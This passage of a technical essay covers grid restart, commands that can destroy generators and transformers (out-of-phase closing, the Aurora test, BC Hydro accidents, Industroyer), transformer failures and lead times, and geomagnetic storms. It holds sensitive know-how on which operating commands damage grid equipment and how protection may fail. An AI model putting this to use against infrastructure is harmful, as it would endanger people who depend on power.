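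Damage lengthens a restart because a cranking path works only if every line, transformer and breaker along it works. During the Iberian restart, operators tried at 21:39 to connect a second line between Cartelle in Spain and Lindoso in Portugal, but a faulty breaker delayed them until 02:37. The delay did little harm because six other lines already joined the two countries. The same fault on the only route out of a black-start plant would have held up everything beyond the breaker for about five hours.

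Suppose a path has 20 components and each has a 2% chance of being unusable. The path works with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If each component's chance of being unusable rises to 10%, the probability that the path works drops to 12%. Operators who could keep trying new paths like this would have an average of about 0.5 failures before succeeding in the first case and about 7 in the second. If each failure adds an hour and a half, roughly the time southern Spain lost when the Moroccan supply tripped, the average delay grows from 45 minutes to almost 11 hours. By then many substation batteries would be flat and the thermal plants would be colder.

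Real grids rarely have that many separate paths. If the only path to a large plant runs through a destroyed transformer, the plant cannot rejoin the grid until engineers bypass or replace the transformer. Damaged equipment may also look sound until voltage reaches it, then short-circuit and trip the whole island.

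## Grid commands that destroy equipment

Most commands from a grid operator can at worst cause an outage. Opening a breaker or lowering a generator's output takes energy away from equipment and leaves it idle but intact. Equipment breaks when a command exposes it to too much current, heat or speed, or disables the protection against them.

| Command | What usually happens | Worst physical result |
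|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker | Customers or a power plant lose their connection | Outage, possibly a cascade |
| Lower a generator's output | Other generators make up the difference | Outage through load shedding |
| Load a line or transformer past its heat limit | Relays trip it | Melted conductors, burnt insulation |
| Raise a machine's speed past its limit | Overspeed protection shuts it down | Rotor bursts |
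| Re-energise equipment that has just tripped on an internal fault | It trips again | Repairable damage becomes total loss |
| Close a breaker between live sections that are out of step | A relay blocks the command | Broken shaft, ruined windings or transformer |
| Disable protection | Nothing, until the next fault | Loss of equipment that a trip would have saved |

The last column applies when the usual safeguards are missing, faulty or wrongly set, so a destructive command generally does damage only if there is a second failure. The sorting has exceptions, such as opening a breaker, which can wreck a turbine if it cuts off the oil pumps and their backups also fail.

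The best-known case of equipment being destroyed by running too fast happened outside the grid. Stuxnet, malware written for a uranium-enrichment plant in Iran, drove centrifuges to speeds at which they burst, according to *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by the US industrial cybersecurity company Dragos.

Unlike overheating, out-of-phase closing leaves no time for a relay to act, because the current and torque peak almost as soon as the breaker closes. A relay that trips afterwards can shorten the stress, but only a check before the breaker closes can prevent it.

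### From a voltage mismatch to a broken shaft

If a breaker connects a generator while its voltage wave is an angle δ away from the grid's, the voltages on the breaker's two sides differ, and the difference drives a current. Picture each voltage as an arrow of length V, with both arrows starting at the same point and an angle δ between them. Their tips are 2V sin(δ/2) apart. Dividing that by X, the combined reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the generator, its transformer and the grid, gives the current:

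I = 2V sin(δ/2) / X

Engineers usually work in per unit, meaning multiples of the machine's rated values. V is then 1, and 0.3 is a reasonable value of X for a large generator on a strong grid.

The current flows through the stator, the stationary coils around the rotor, and its magnetic field wrenches the rotor toward the grid's position. For the peak torque, Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, use the estimate

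T ≈ (V² / X) × (sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2)).

The sin δ term is the steady pull between two misaligned magnetic fields. The other term pulsates at the grid's frequency because the current starts with a direct-current component that fades.

The coils also push against one another and against the iron that holds them. These forces grow with the square of the current, as Howard, Andrews and colleagues (2019) note in *Lessons Learned From Generator Destructive Testing*. With X = 0.3, the formulas give these multiples of the rated values:

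| Angle δ | Current | Force on windings | Peak torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 3.3 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 120° | 5.8 | 33 | 8.7 |
| 180° | 6.7 | 44 | 6.7 |

Current is highest when the generator and grid voltages are 180 degrees out of phase, but torque on the shaft is highest at about 120 degrees. North American design standards require a generator to tolerate its breaker closing at up to 10 degrees out of phase, where the peak torque is close to what the shaft carries at full load.

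The same standards require a generator to survive a short circuit at its own terminals. If the generator accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 per-unit reactance, a terminal short circuit draws 1/0.2, or 5, times rated current. Closing at 180 degrees draws a third more current and puts nearly 80% more force on the windings. A weaker connection to the grid makes out-of-phase closing milder because it adds reactance. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) calculates that once the reactance outside the generator exceeds about 1.6 times the generator's own, no closing angle can produce more torque than a short circuit at the terminals.

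The sudden torque acts on the generator's rotor while momentum keeps the turbine turning at the other end of the shaft. The shaft twists, springs back and may oscillate for several seconds. IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a guide by a committee of relay engineers, lists bearings, keyways and the roots of turbine blades among the parts that can fail. One bad closing may break something immediately, or it may only use up part of the metal's fatigue life, without visible damage. The ends of the stator coils, which stick out beyond the iron core, can also bend, cracking their insulation. According to a generator standard that EPRI quotes, the worst cases may require a partial or total rewind of the stator, extensive repair or replacement of the rotor, or both.

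### The Aurora test

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, destroyed a diesel generator by closing its breaker out of phase. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to show that an attack through a computer could break heavy machinery. It had spent several years demonstrating that hackers could get into industrial control systems, but had not persuaded many executives that this mattered. Waltman's article *Aurora*, based on files that the department later released, reports that the test took almost a year to plan and that the project cost more than $2 million.

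The generator weighed 27 tons and could produce 2.25 MW. The researchers connected it to a substation at the laboratory, then used a computer to open its breaker and close it out of phase several times. The machine jumped each time the breaker closed. A rubber coupling between the engine and the alternator, the part that generates the electricity, broke up and threw out black fragments. The engine then broke apart, and some pieces landed about 25 metres away. When the researchers dismantled the alternator, they found signs of overheating. The test lasted about three minutes, partly because they stopped to assess the damage. They had modelled the test for weeks, but Gizmodo reports that its violence still surprised them.

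Accounts of the protection in place during the Aurora test come mainly from people who worked on Aurora or on the equipment meant to counter it. According to Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, the relay experts who planned the test did not disable any equipment such as synchronism-check relays, which block out-of-phase closing. Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who co-wrote that article, says in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the testers did not hack the relays or bypass any protection. But he also says they used "the appropriate relay settings", so it is hard to tell how closely the test setup matched an ordinary power plant.

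The test showed that commands to a breaker can destroy a real generator. It can't be used to estimate how often an attempt elsewhere would succeed, because the researchers chose the site and the equipment. The damage is also hard to extrapolate to larger machines. A large steam turbine has a long steel shaft with its own natural frequencies, rather than the rubber coupling in the test, and it normally connects through a transformer, whose reactance limits the current. The researchers also closed the breaker repeatedly on a single machine, so the test provides little evidence of what one accidental closing would do.

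### The dispute over protection

Weiss argues that Aurora exposed a gap in the protection of nearly every grid, because the damage happens before ordinary relays can respond. He quotes one of the three industry participants in the test, who thought any competent protection engineer with access could get the same result. He also says that similar events have since caused serious damage, including to the chiller motors of a US data centre, but he gives few details for checking this claim.

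Dragos, by contrast, said in a 2019 report quoted by Control Global that directly manipulating equipment to produce an Aurora-like effect was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible".

Protection engineers have mostly taken a position between these. Zeller (2010), in *Myth or Reality*, concedes that standard generator protection would not stop a well-executed attack, but describes inexpensive ways to make one much harder. One is to put a synchronism check on every breaker that can connect the generator to the grid, including breakers outside the plant, and to apply it to closing commands from every source. Another is to delay closing so that the generator's own protection can disconnect it first. EPRI wrote of a "possible gap" and noted that a switching error could have the same effect as an attack.

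Zeller's employer, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, also sold one of the two devices then on the market for detecting an Aurora event and disconnecting the equipment at risk. The devices cost at most a few thousand dollars each, but by 2013 only two utilities were installing them, according to Power Magazine. Quanta Technology, the consultancy that wrote EPRI's report, tested several such devices on a simulator and found none reliable enough for general use. Weiss objected that the tests included conditions the devices weren't meant to handle.

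The parties to this dispute agree on the physics but disagree about how many breakers lack a working check and how easily someone could bypass one. A survey of breakers would answer those questions better than another test that destroys a generator, but none of the parties cites such a survey. Accidents at working power plants do show how the relays behave when the check fails.

### Accidents without an attacker

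In December 2021, BC Hydro, the main power company in British Columbia, connected a 526 MVA hydroelectric generator to the grid 180 degrees out of phase, and it did so again four days later.

The generator was returning to service after its owner replaced its transformer and control panels. An installer had wired a small measuring transformer from a drawing that showed its terminals in the wrong arrangement. This inverted one of the two voltage signals that the plant compared before closing the breaker. The automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators watch and the synchronism-check relay all used that signal, so all three showed a perfect match when the two voltages were exactly opposed.

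A routine test should have caught the mistake, but the worker who ran the test left out the crucial measurement. Whoever typed up the results started from another generator's report, the perfect figures in that report remained in place of the missing ones, and a reviewer approved the result.

The automatic synchroniser made the first closing, on 3 December. Another generator at the plant tripped, and the crew traced that to a fault in its speed controller. They suspected the synchroniser had closed at a poor angle, so on 7 December they carefully closed the breaker by hand when the dial showed zero. Current peaked at 232,000 amperes. The rotor took about half a second to swing into line with the grid, overshot, and for a moment the generator drew nearly three times its rated power. None of its relays tripped, and the crew went on to run a 30-hour test of the new transformer. They looked at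 the recorded currents only after the test, and then realised what had happened.

Nagpal and colleagues estimated that the second closing produced about 5 times the rated current and 3.7 times the rated torque. Extensive tests found no damage, though they could not measure how much of the shaft's fatigue life the two closings had used.

The relays did not operate because they are designed to detect other problems, such as internal short circuits or a lost magnetic field. BC Hydro's protection against out-of-phase closing was on the breaker it normally uses to connect the generator, but the crew was testing a backup route through a 500-kilovolt breaker. Adding a trip to that breaker would have risked making it fail. A breaker interrupts alternating current as it passes through zero, and after an out-of-phase closing the direct-current component can keep the current from reaching zero for several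 cycles. Over ten years, five of BC Hydro's fairly new 500-kilovolt breakers had failed while interrupting currents with even a small direct-current component.

So Weiss is right that ordinary relays may not respond. But this generator, more than 200 times the size of the one in Idaho, had no detectable damage after two closings at the angle of maximum current.

A combined-cycle plant in the US Southwest was less lucky. Engineers were commissioning a new breaker for a gas turbine when an input on a fault recorder short-circuited and sent the breaker a signal to close. The generator was close to 180 degrees out of phase with the grid. According to Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis*, the current reached 29,650 amperes, about 6.6 times the rated value and slightly more than a short circuit at the generator's terminals would have produced.

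Relays cleared the fault in about a ninth of a second, but the forces had already damaged a winding in the transformer between the generator and the grid. Staff then tried twice to re-energise the transformer to restore power to the plant's own equipment. It tripped both times, and by the last attempt a fault from one phase to earth had spread to a second phase. The owner had to replace the transformer. The generator showed no earth fault when it reconnected several weeks later. A large transformer usually takes much longer than that to obtain, so the owner presumably found a spare.

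An out-of-phase closing can also damage a generator's rotor. IEEE PSRC reports that this happened in December 2020 to an 800 MVA steam-turbine generator, which was then out of service for 98 days at a total cost of about $16 million. The harm was mainly the cost of the repair and of replacement power, because other plants would have supplied most or all of the missing energy. At full output, the generator could have produced up to 1,880 GWh in that time, several times the energy that Spanish customers went without in the Iberian blackout.

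Closings at smaller angles may do less damage. Energy Central also describes one near 60 degrees, caused by bad timing, in which the generator tripped. The committee says that reports of damaging out-of-phase closings are increasing, but gives no rate. Better recording may explain part of the rise, and closings that cause no trip or damage can easily go unnoticed.

An agent could cause similar accidents by mistake. At BC Hydro, the synchroniser and the crew both acted correctly on a false reading, and an agent with the same three instruments would have had no reason to doubt it. The synchronism check was meant to catch such errors, but it was not an independent safeguard because it shared its input with the devices it was checking. The staff in the Southwest made a different mistake, which any operator under pressure to restore power could repeat. Energy Central advises examining the relay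 recordings after a trip before trying to re-energise anything.

### Kyiv, December 2016

On 17 December 2016, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The outage disconnected about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, according to OT Security Notes (2026). Operators restored power in just over an hour, so the energy lost was about 0.2 GWh, around a thousandth of Spain's loss in April 2025. A year earlier, attackers had cut off more Ukrainian customers for up to six hours.

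The malware, which investigators call Industroyer or Crashoverride, could operate breakers without a person controlling it. Dragos judged in its first assessment, in June 2017, that even an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, "not weeks or more".

Two years later, the company's analyst Joe Slowik concluded that the attackers had probably wanted to do much more damage, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The malware included a tool for making protective relays stop responding, which would have added little to an outage that the open breakers had already caused. Slowik argues that the attackers expected operators to restore power quickly and wanted the substation to be unprotected when they did. Dragos estimated that the outage could have lasted months or longer if this had caused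 physical damage.

The tool failed because of errors in its code, and the attackers also reached fewer control systems than they had intended. Slowik inferred the plan from the malware's contents, and no one has shown that it would have worked. Even with the substation's relays disabled, equipment would have broken only after a short circuit or a severe overload, and protection elsewhere on the grid might have cleared the fault. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik also thought other safeguards might have prevented the damage.

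## Large power transformers: failure, replacement and spares

Large power transformers are among the hardest pieces of grid equipment to replace. Manufacturers build each one to order, and it can weigh several hundred tonnes. Many in service are also old. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from a group of executives who advise the US president, cites a 2020 government study that put their average age in the United States at 38 years.

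### How a transformer works and how it fails

A transformer consists of copper coils, called windings, around a core of thin steel sheets. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in another winding. A winding with three times as many turns has three times the voltage.

Paper insulates the copper turns from one another. The core and windings stand in a steel tank full of oil, which adds to the insulation and carries heat to radiators outside. Conductors pass through the tank wall inside bushings, long insulators that keep the high voltage away from the earthed steel.

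Heat makes the paper brittle, usually over decades. The standard US guide to transformer loading compares the rate of ageing with that at 110 °C, a temperature at which the insulation lasts roughly 20 years. If the hottest part of the winding is at T degrees Celsius, the paper ages faster by a factor of

F = exp(15,000/383 − 15,000/(T + 273)).

If a transformer has been running at full load on a 30 °C day, with its hottest point at 110 °C, and the load rises to 150%, the copper heats up within minutes, but the many tonnes of oil take hours. With typical values, the hottest point reaches about 145 °C after half an hour and 180 °C after most of a day. At 180 °C, F is about 425, so each hour uses up nearly 18 days of the insulation's life. The slow rise in temperature leaves time for an alarm, a relay or an operator to act. A more immediate danger is that, above roughly 140 °C, moisture in the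 paper can form bubbles of gas. Gas insulates much less well than oil, so an electric arc may jump across it.

Short circuits do their damage much faster. If a transformer has a reactance of 0.12 per unit and the grid feeding it is strong, a short circuit just beyond it draws about 8 times the rated current (1/0.12). The force on the windings peaks at about 70 times normal within about a hundredth of a second, before any breaker can open, and can buckle the copper and tear the paper insulation. New transformers should survive this, but old ones with brittle paper may not. A bent winding may keep working until the next short circuit.

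An arc inside the tank or a bushing breaks the oil down into flammable gas. The gas pressure can burst the bushing or split the tank, and the hot oil may catch fire when it reaches the air.

| Failure | Could an operating command cause it? | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated insulation | Yes, through a long overload, if the temperature protection also fails | Usually hours |
| Windings bent by fault current | Yes, through out-of-phase closing or re-energising faulty equipment | About a hundredth of a second |
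| Failed bushing | Rarely, though a voltage surge from switching can break one that is already weak | Years of decay, then a fraction of a second |
| Oil fire | Only by causing one of the other failures | Seconds to ignite, days to burn out |

So the commands that threaten a transformer most quickly are the same ones that wrecked the transformer in the US Southwest.

### North Hyde, March 2025

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, a transformer bushing short-circuited at North Hyde substation in west London. Relays cut the power in about a ninth of a second, but the transformer still caught fire. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, concludes that moisture had most likely entered the bushing.

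The transformer's owner, National Grid, had evidence of the problem almost seven years earlier. An oil sample from July 2018 put the bushing in the worst category for moisture, which meant an imminent fault under the company's guidance. Staff recorded the result, but nobody replaced the bushing or took the transformer out of service. National Grid also rated the transformer's condition at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its life, but the rating left out the bushings because they are replaceable parts. Even those can have lead times of two years, according to Patel (2026) in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*.

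At first the fire cut nobody off. North Hyde had three transformers, two carrying load and one on standby, and the standby unit switched in automatically. But the two loaded transformers, both dating from 1968, stood close together with no fire barrier between them. Porcelain from the exploding bushing damaged a bushing on the second transformer, and the fire burned its control wiring. The second transformer tripped 28 minutes after the first. The standby unit was about 30 metres away and undamaged, but it shared a high-voltage circuit with the second transformer and lost its supply too. This cut power to 71,655 customers at 23:49.

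Engineers began switching customers to neighbouring substations at 00:06, and about 42,000 had power again by 00:47. By 04:00 the cables used for this had no capacity left, and 4,868 homes were still without power. At 09:49 a higher-voltage connection from another substation, Iver, restored power to part of North Hyde. All but two of the local network company's customers had power by 12:24, and smaller companies reconnected theirs by 15:00.

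The outage cut off 96 MVA of demand. If all of it had stayed off until 12:24, the unserved energy would have been about 1.2 GWh, around 0.5% of the unserved energy in Spain's April 2025 blackout. The true figure was much lower because most customers had power back within an hour or two.

Heathrow Airport had two other supply points that still worked, but it closed for most of the next day. Each supply point fed a different part of the airport, and staff had to reconnect the network by hand. Heathrow had estimated in its plans that this would take 10 to 12 hours. Power was back in all the terminals by 10:56. After safety checks, some flights resumed late that day, and the airport was fully operational on 22 March, according to NESO.

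Repairing the substation took much longer. In June 2025, National Grid planned to return the second transformer to service that summer and to replace the burnt one by early 2026. That would be less than a year after the fire, which is much shorter than the usual lead time, so the company may have had a spare or already had a suitable transformer on order.

### Metcalf, April 2013

In the early hours of 16 April 2013, gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) lists damage to 10 of the 11 single-phase transformers on the 500-kilovolt side and 3 of the 4 transformer banks on the 230-kilovolt side. A bank may consist of three single-phase transformers, each carrying one of the three alternating currents in a normal high-voltage supply. This may be why Smith (2014), in the Wall Street Journal,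 gave a higher total of 17 transformers.

No customer lost power. Operators routed electricity around the Metcalf substation and asked power plants in Silicon Valley to generate more. The damage, mostly to radiators and oil tanks, cost $15.4 million and took 27 days to repair. The operator also switched off all 11 of the 500-kilovolt transformers to prevent further harm. A hole in a tank is much easier to repair than a burnt winding, so the 27-day repair is a poor guide to how long recovery would take if 17 transformers had internal damage.

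Rerouting worked at Metcalf and North Hyde because other equipment had spare capacity. Both failures happened at night, when demand is low, and each affected a single site with strong connections to the surrounding grid. Even so, the cables around North Hyde reached their limits before every home had power. On a hot afternoon or a cold evening, more customers would probably have had to wait for power.

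### Building and delivering a replacement

A transformer's voltages must match the lines on either side. If it shares load with another transformer, their reactances should also match, or one will carry more than its share and overheat. Utilities also want different layouts and sizes. Most orders therefore begin with months of design work and approvals.

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetises easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that only one mill in the United States makes it. Workers cut the steel into thin sheets, stack them, and wind paper-covered copper into coils, doing much of this work by hand. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that manufacturers struggle to hire and keep qualified workers, and that the variety of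 designs makes automation difficult.

The factory then dries the finished windings by heating them under vacuum for days. Their paper insulation absorbs moisture from the air, and moisture can destroy high-voltage insulation, as North Hyde showed. Once the windings are dry, the factory fills the tank with oil. Engineers test the transformer at voltages well above those of normal service, including sudden pulses that imitate lightning. If the insulation fails, the factory may have to take the transformer apart and rewind it, which can add months.

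Workers usually drain the oil and remove the bushings and radiators before transport, but the transformer is still too heavy for ordinary trucks and many bridges. According to Transformer Magazine, a 200-tonne transformer that National Grid delivered to Monk Fryston in Yorkshire travelled from the docks at Goole on an 80-metre-long vehicle, at low speed and with a police escort. At the site, a crew refits the parts, removes air and moisture from the tank, refills it with oil and repeats many of the tests. This normally takes several weeks.

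Much of today's lead time is spent waiting for a production slot. The council put the average lead time at around 50 weeks in 2021, when building a transformer presumably took about as long as it does now. If so, an owner who moved to the front of the queue might get a transformer about a year and a half sooner, but another buyer would then have to wait longer.

In an emergency, a manufacturer can also reuse the lost transformer's drawings, work extra shifts and start before all the paperwork is complete. Authorities can speed up road permits, and crews can prepare the site in advance. Drying is harder to shorten because rushing it can leave moisture behind, and skipping tests risks delivering a transformer that fails when switched on. If the core and tank survive, rewinding the damaged transformer may be quicker than buying a new one.

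### Current lead times

The 128-week average mentioned earlier comes from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that the same survey found an average of 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to grid voltage. The four-year figure for high-capacity transformers comes from PwC analysts, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*.

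| Date | Equipment | Lead time | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | About 50 weeks | Wood Mackenzie | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks | Wood Mackenzie | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
| 2024 | Large transformers, range | 80 to 210 weeks | Wood Mackenzie | National Infrastructure Advisory Council |
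| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie survey | POWER Magazine |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks | Wood Mackenzie survey | POWER Magazine |
| 2026 | High-capacity transformers, longest | 4 years | PwC analysts | ESS News |
| November 2026 | Transformers in general | More than 2 years | No survey named | Tuddenham |

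The averages suggest that waits rose steeply after 2021 and have stayed above two years since. These figures don't show that waits have doubled since 2025, because the four-year figure is the top of a range. The range for large transformers already reached 210 weeks (about four years) in 2024, when one US factory was quoting five years.

Demand is the main reason. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose by 116% for substation transformers and by 274% for generator step-up transformers, as data centres, new power plants and the replacement of old equipment all required transformers from the same factories. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand.

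Patrick Tarver, a broker who owns Bolt Electrical, told POWER Magazine there is no transformer shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the initial drawings. In his view, the delay comes from utilities' lists of approved suppliers and layers of internal rules, which keep them from considering manufacturers who could deliver sooner.

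Tarver earns a markup of 12 to 15% on what he sells, so he has an interest in making this argument. His figure also leaves out the time before the drawings are approved and covers standard designs. But he could be partly right even if the survey is accurate, because a utility that buys only from a few approved manufacturers will report those manufacturers' waits. POWER Magazine found his claim hard to check and pointed out that many utilities face real constraints, such as testing standards and domestic content rules. In an emergency, a utility might waive some of its purchasing rules, but it would still need a transformer that fits.

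Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose study Tuddenham describes, expect a US transformer shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if demand stays high. A severe disruption to trade in materials would raise it to about 25%. If demand grows only modestly, they expect enough transformers but shortages of other grid equipment.

### Sharing spares

A spare avoids the wait for a new transformer to be built, provided it matches the lost one and the owner can get it to the site. Many utilities keep a few of their own. Sharing spares makes sense because a company may need a particular one only once in decades, but a disaster can leave several companies needing the same spare at once.

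The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), an association of US investor-owned utilities, runs the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP). Members must keep an agreed number of spares and sell them to another member in need. The obligation to sell applies only after a terrorist attack that destroys or disables substations and leads the president to declare an emergency. It would not cover a transformer lost to a storm, a bad bushing or an agent's mistake.

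After any kind of failure, SpareConnect can put a transformer's owner in touch with other companies that may have a suitable spare. The companies negotiate a deal themselves, and no participant has to give up a transformer. Grid Assurance, a company founded by large utilities, buys spares and stores them in warehouses for its subscribers, who have a claim on them after events such as attacks, earthquakes and severe storms. The protection depends on how many transformers of each type the company holds, and a utility that doesn't subscribe cannot count on getting one.

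In March 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security and several companies tested a recovery transformer designed to be easy to move and install. It consisted of three single-phase units, each much lighter than a single transformer with the capacity of all three. Crews moved them by road from St. Louis to a substation in the Houston area and had them running in less than a week. The trial showed that the last stages of replacement can take days instead of weeks. It did not shorten manufacturing, because the units were already built. The units also suited only one combination of voltages.

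Congress asked the Energy Department in 2015 to plan a strategic transformer reserve. In its 2017 report, the department favoured a voluntary, industry-led approach over a government-owned stockpile. This avoided the cost of buying and storing equipment that might not fit where it was needed, but it left each utility to decide how much to spend on protection against a rare disaster whose costs would fall mostly on its customers.

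The National Infrastructure Advisory Council proposed a virtual reserve of transformers in 2024, with the government as buyer of last resort. Manufacturers had been reluctant to expand because earlier booms in demand had ended in slumps, and a guaranteed buyer would reduce the risk of building more than utilities order. The council also wanted more standard designs. The reserve would probably depend on them, since a transformer that fits only one substation is little use as a general spare. Until factories caught up with demand, the reserve would delay other projects by holding transformers that utilities could have installed.

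The most visible change since then has been new factories. Siemens Energy expects to begin making large power transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to open a large plant in South Boston, Virginia, in 2028. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) describes another Hitachi plant, in Mississippi, for transformers of 10 to 160 MVA and up to 230 kilovolts. That plant could ease the general shortage but would not supply the largest transformers.

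Better use of existing lines could also help by giving operators more room to reroute power. In September 2026 the Energy Department committed $1.9 billion to 31 projects with that aim, according to Tuddenham.

### How far spares shorten the wait

Suppose a disaster destroys 12 large transformers. Their owners find four compatible spares, which take 8 weeks to install, and order eight new transformers at the 2025 average of 128 weeks. Leaving out the time to install the new ones, the mean wait is

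(4 × 8 + 8 × 128) / 12 = 88 weeks.

No substation actually waits 88 weeks. Four are back within two months, while the other eight wait about two and a half years. Each additional spare cuts the mean by 10 weeks. The result also depends on whose lead time is right:

| Wait for a new transformer | Mean wait with 4 spares | Mean wait with 8 spares |
|---|---|---|
| 61 weeks (Tarver's 14 months) | 43 weeks | 26 weeks |
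| 128 weeks (2025 average) | 88 weeks | 48 weeks |
| 208 weeks (PwC's four years) | 141 weeks | 75 weeks |

With a 128-week lead time, finding four more spares shortens the mean wait by 40 weeks, almost as much as buying all the new transformers from a supplier who delivers as fast as Tarver says he can. The table's figures are based on all the new transformers arriving together. If the factory could deliver only one every four weeks after the first, the 88-week mean wait would rise to about 97 weeks.

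### Would losing nine substations black out the United States for 18 months?

In March 2014, Smith reported on an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. FERC had modelled what would happen if the country lost some of its most important substations on a very hot day. People who knew of the results said that losing nine could bring down all three main US grids. Several sets of nine had a similar effect. Some federal officials thought the study might overstate the danger, while some outside experts said other simulations gave similar results.

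The 18-month figure comes from a memo that FERC's director of external affairs wrote to help the chairman explain the study. According to the memo, destroying nine substations and a transformer manufacturer would cause a national blackout of "at least 18 months, probably longer". Later accounts often leave out the manufacturer.

The memo's figure of eighteen months, or 78 weeks, is a reasonable estimate of how long it would take to replace the transformers. It is a little less than the example's mean of 88 weeks, and may be too low at today's lead times. But it is a poor estimate of how long the country would be without power, because nearly all of the 55,000 US substations and most power plants would still be intact, and operators could restart the grid around the missing transformers.

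If each of the nine substations lost six 600 MVA transformers, the grid would lose 54 transformers that could carry roughly 32 GW. That is about 7% of average US demand, which is somewhat under 500 GW, and rerouting would replace part of it. The lasting shortage could be worse in a region where a lost substation had connected several large power plants or most of the lines from outside. Utilities there might need rolling blackouts for months, mainly when demand is high.

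The restart could also take much longer than Spain's. Cranking paths might run through the destroyed substations, and if all three grids were down, no working neighbour could help. With so little margin, a restored grid could collapse again, as Cuba's has done repeatedly. Some regions could therefore plausibly lose power for weeks, and the worst-hit places perhaps for longer.

The reported results address whether the grid would collapse. Estimating how long the blackout would last requires simulating how operators would restart the grid without the nine substations, and the reported results include no such simulation. FERC declined to release the study, so outside engineers cannot use its model to run one.

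## Geomagnetic storms and the loss of many transformers at once

A geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun, can stress hundreds of large transformers within the same few minutes, whereas attackers who wanted to destroy nine substations would have to reach all nine. Storms therefore provide evidence of how a grid behaves when equipment across it is stressed at the same time. A control system that sent the same faulty instruction to many sites might have a similar effect.

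### From the Sun to a saturated core

The eruption throws out a cloud of charged particles and magnetic fields, which takes 14 to 96 hours to reach the Earth. The cloud drives currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere, and as these currents shift, they change the magnetic field at the ground. This change creates an electric field, which produces a voltage along the Earth's surface. The strength of the electric field depends on the rock below and on how fast the magnetic field changes, usually given in nanotesla (billionths of a tesla) per minute. The electric field is stronger over resistive rock, such as the ancient shield under much of Quebec, than over conductive ground.

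Large transformers have a connection to earth, so a power line, the transformers at its ends and the ground between them form a loop. The electric field drives a current around it. This current changes so slowly, compared with the 50 or 60 cycles per second of the grid, that it acts like direct current. If E is the electric field along a line of length L, and R is the resistance of the loop, the current is

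I = E L / R.

An electric field of 2 volts per kilometre (V/km) along a 200 km line with a loop resistance of 4 ohms drives a current of 100 amperes, or about 33 amperes in each of the line's three phases. The highest-voltage lines have the lowest resistance, so they carry the most current.

An extra 33 amperes of direct current matters because of its effect on the transformer's core, even though the line may already be carrying a thousand amperes of ordinary current. Alternating current magnetises the core equally in both directions, and designers use most of the magnetism that the steel can hold. Direct current magnetises the core further in one direction, so the steel reaches its limit, or saturates, during one half of each cycle, and the winding draws a sharp spike of current. NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012) includes a simulation of a 100 MVA transformer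 that normally needs 2.2 amperes to magnetise its core. With 33 amperes of direct current in each phase, it drew 118 amperes on average, with peaks of 570.

When the core saturates, its magnetic field spills into the tank wall and the steel plates that hold the core together. The field induces currents there that can make small areas very hot while the oil around them barely warms. Saturation also makes the transformer absorb much more reactive power, which lowers the grid's voltage. The current spikes contain harmonics, components at multiples of the grid's frequency, which can make relays disconnect healthy equipment.

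### Heating against voltage collapse

A storm can pull the voltage too low, the opposite of the overvoltage in Iberia in 2025. Transformers over a wide area all absorb more reactive power at once, and harmonics trip the capacitors and other devices that supply it.

If the voltage collapses, lines and generators trip and the alternating current stops. This largely stops the heating, because a steady magnetic field does not induce currents in the tank and plates. If the voltage holds, the transformers stay saturated as long as the storm drives current through them.

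Voltage can collapse faster than metal heats up. In one 750 MVA transformer that NERC describes, the plates beside the core warm with a time constant τ of about five minutes. After a time t at constant current, they have reached a fraction

1 − exp(−t/τ)

of their final temperature rise. Quebec's grid collapsed in 92 seconds in 1989, which would be enough for about 26%. If a grid held out for 15 minutes, the figure would be 95%. For a current that would eventually heat the plates by 200 °C, that is the difference between a rise of about 53 °C and one of 190 °C.

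A weaker storm may therefore be worse for transformers than the most intense one, because it could overheat vulnerable units without causing the blackout that would have saved them. But the most intense storms come in bursts over a day or more, so operators might restart the grid just before the next burst.

### Quebec and New Jersey, March 1989

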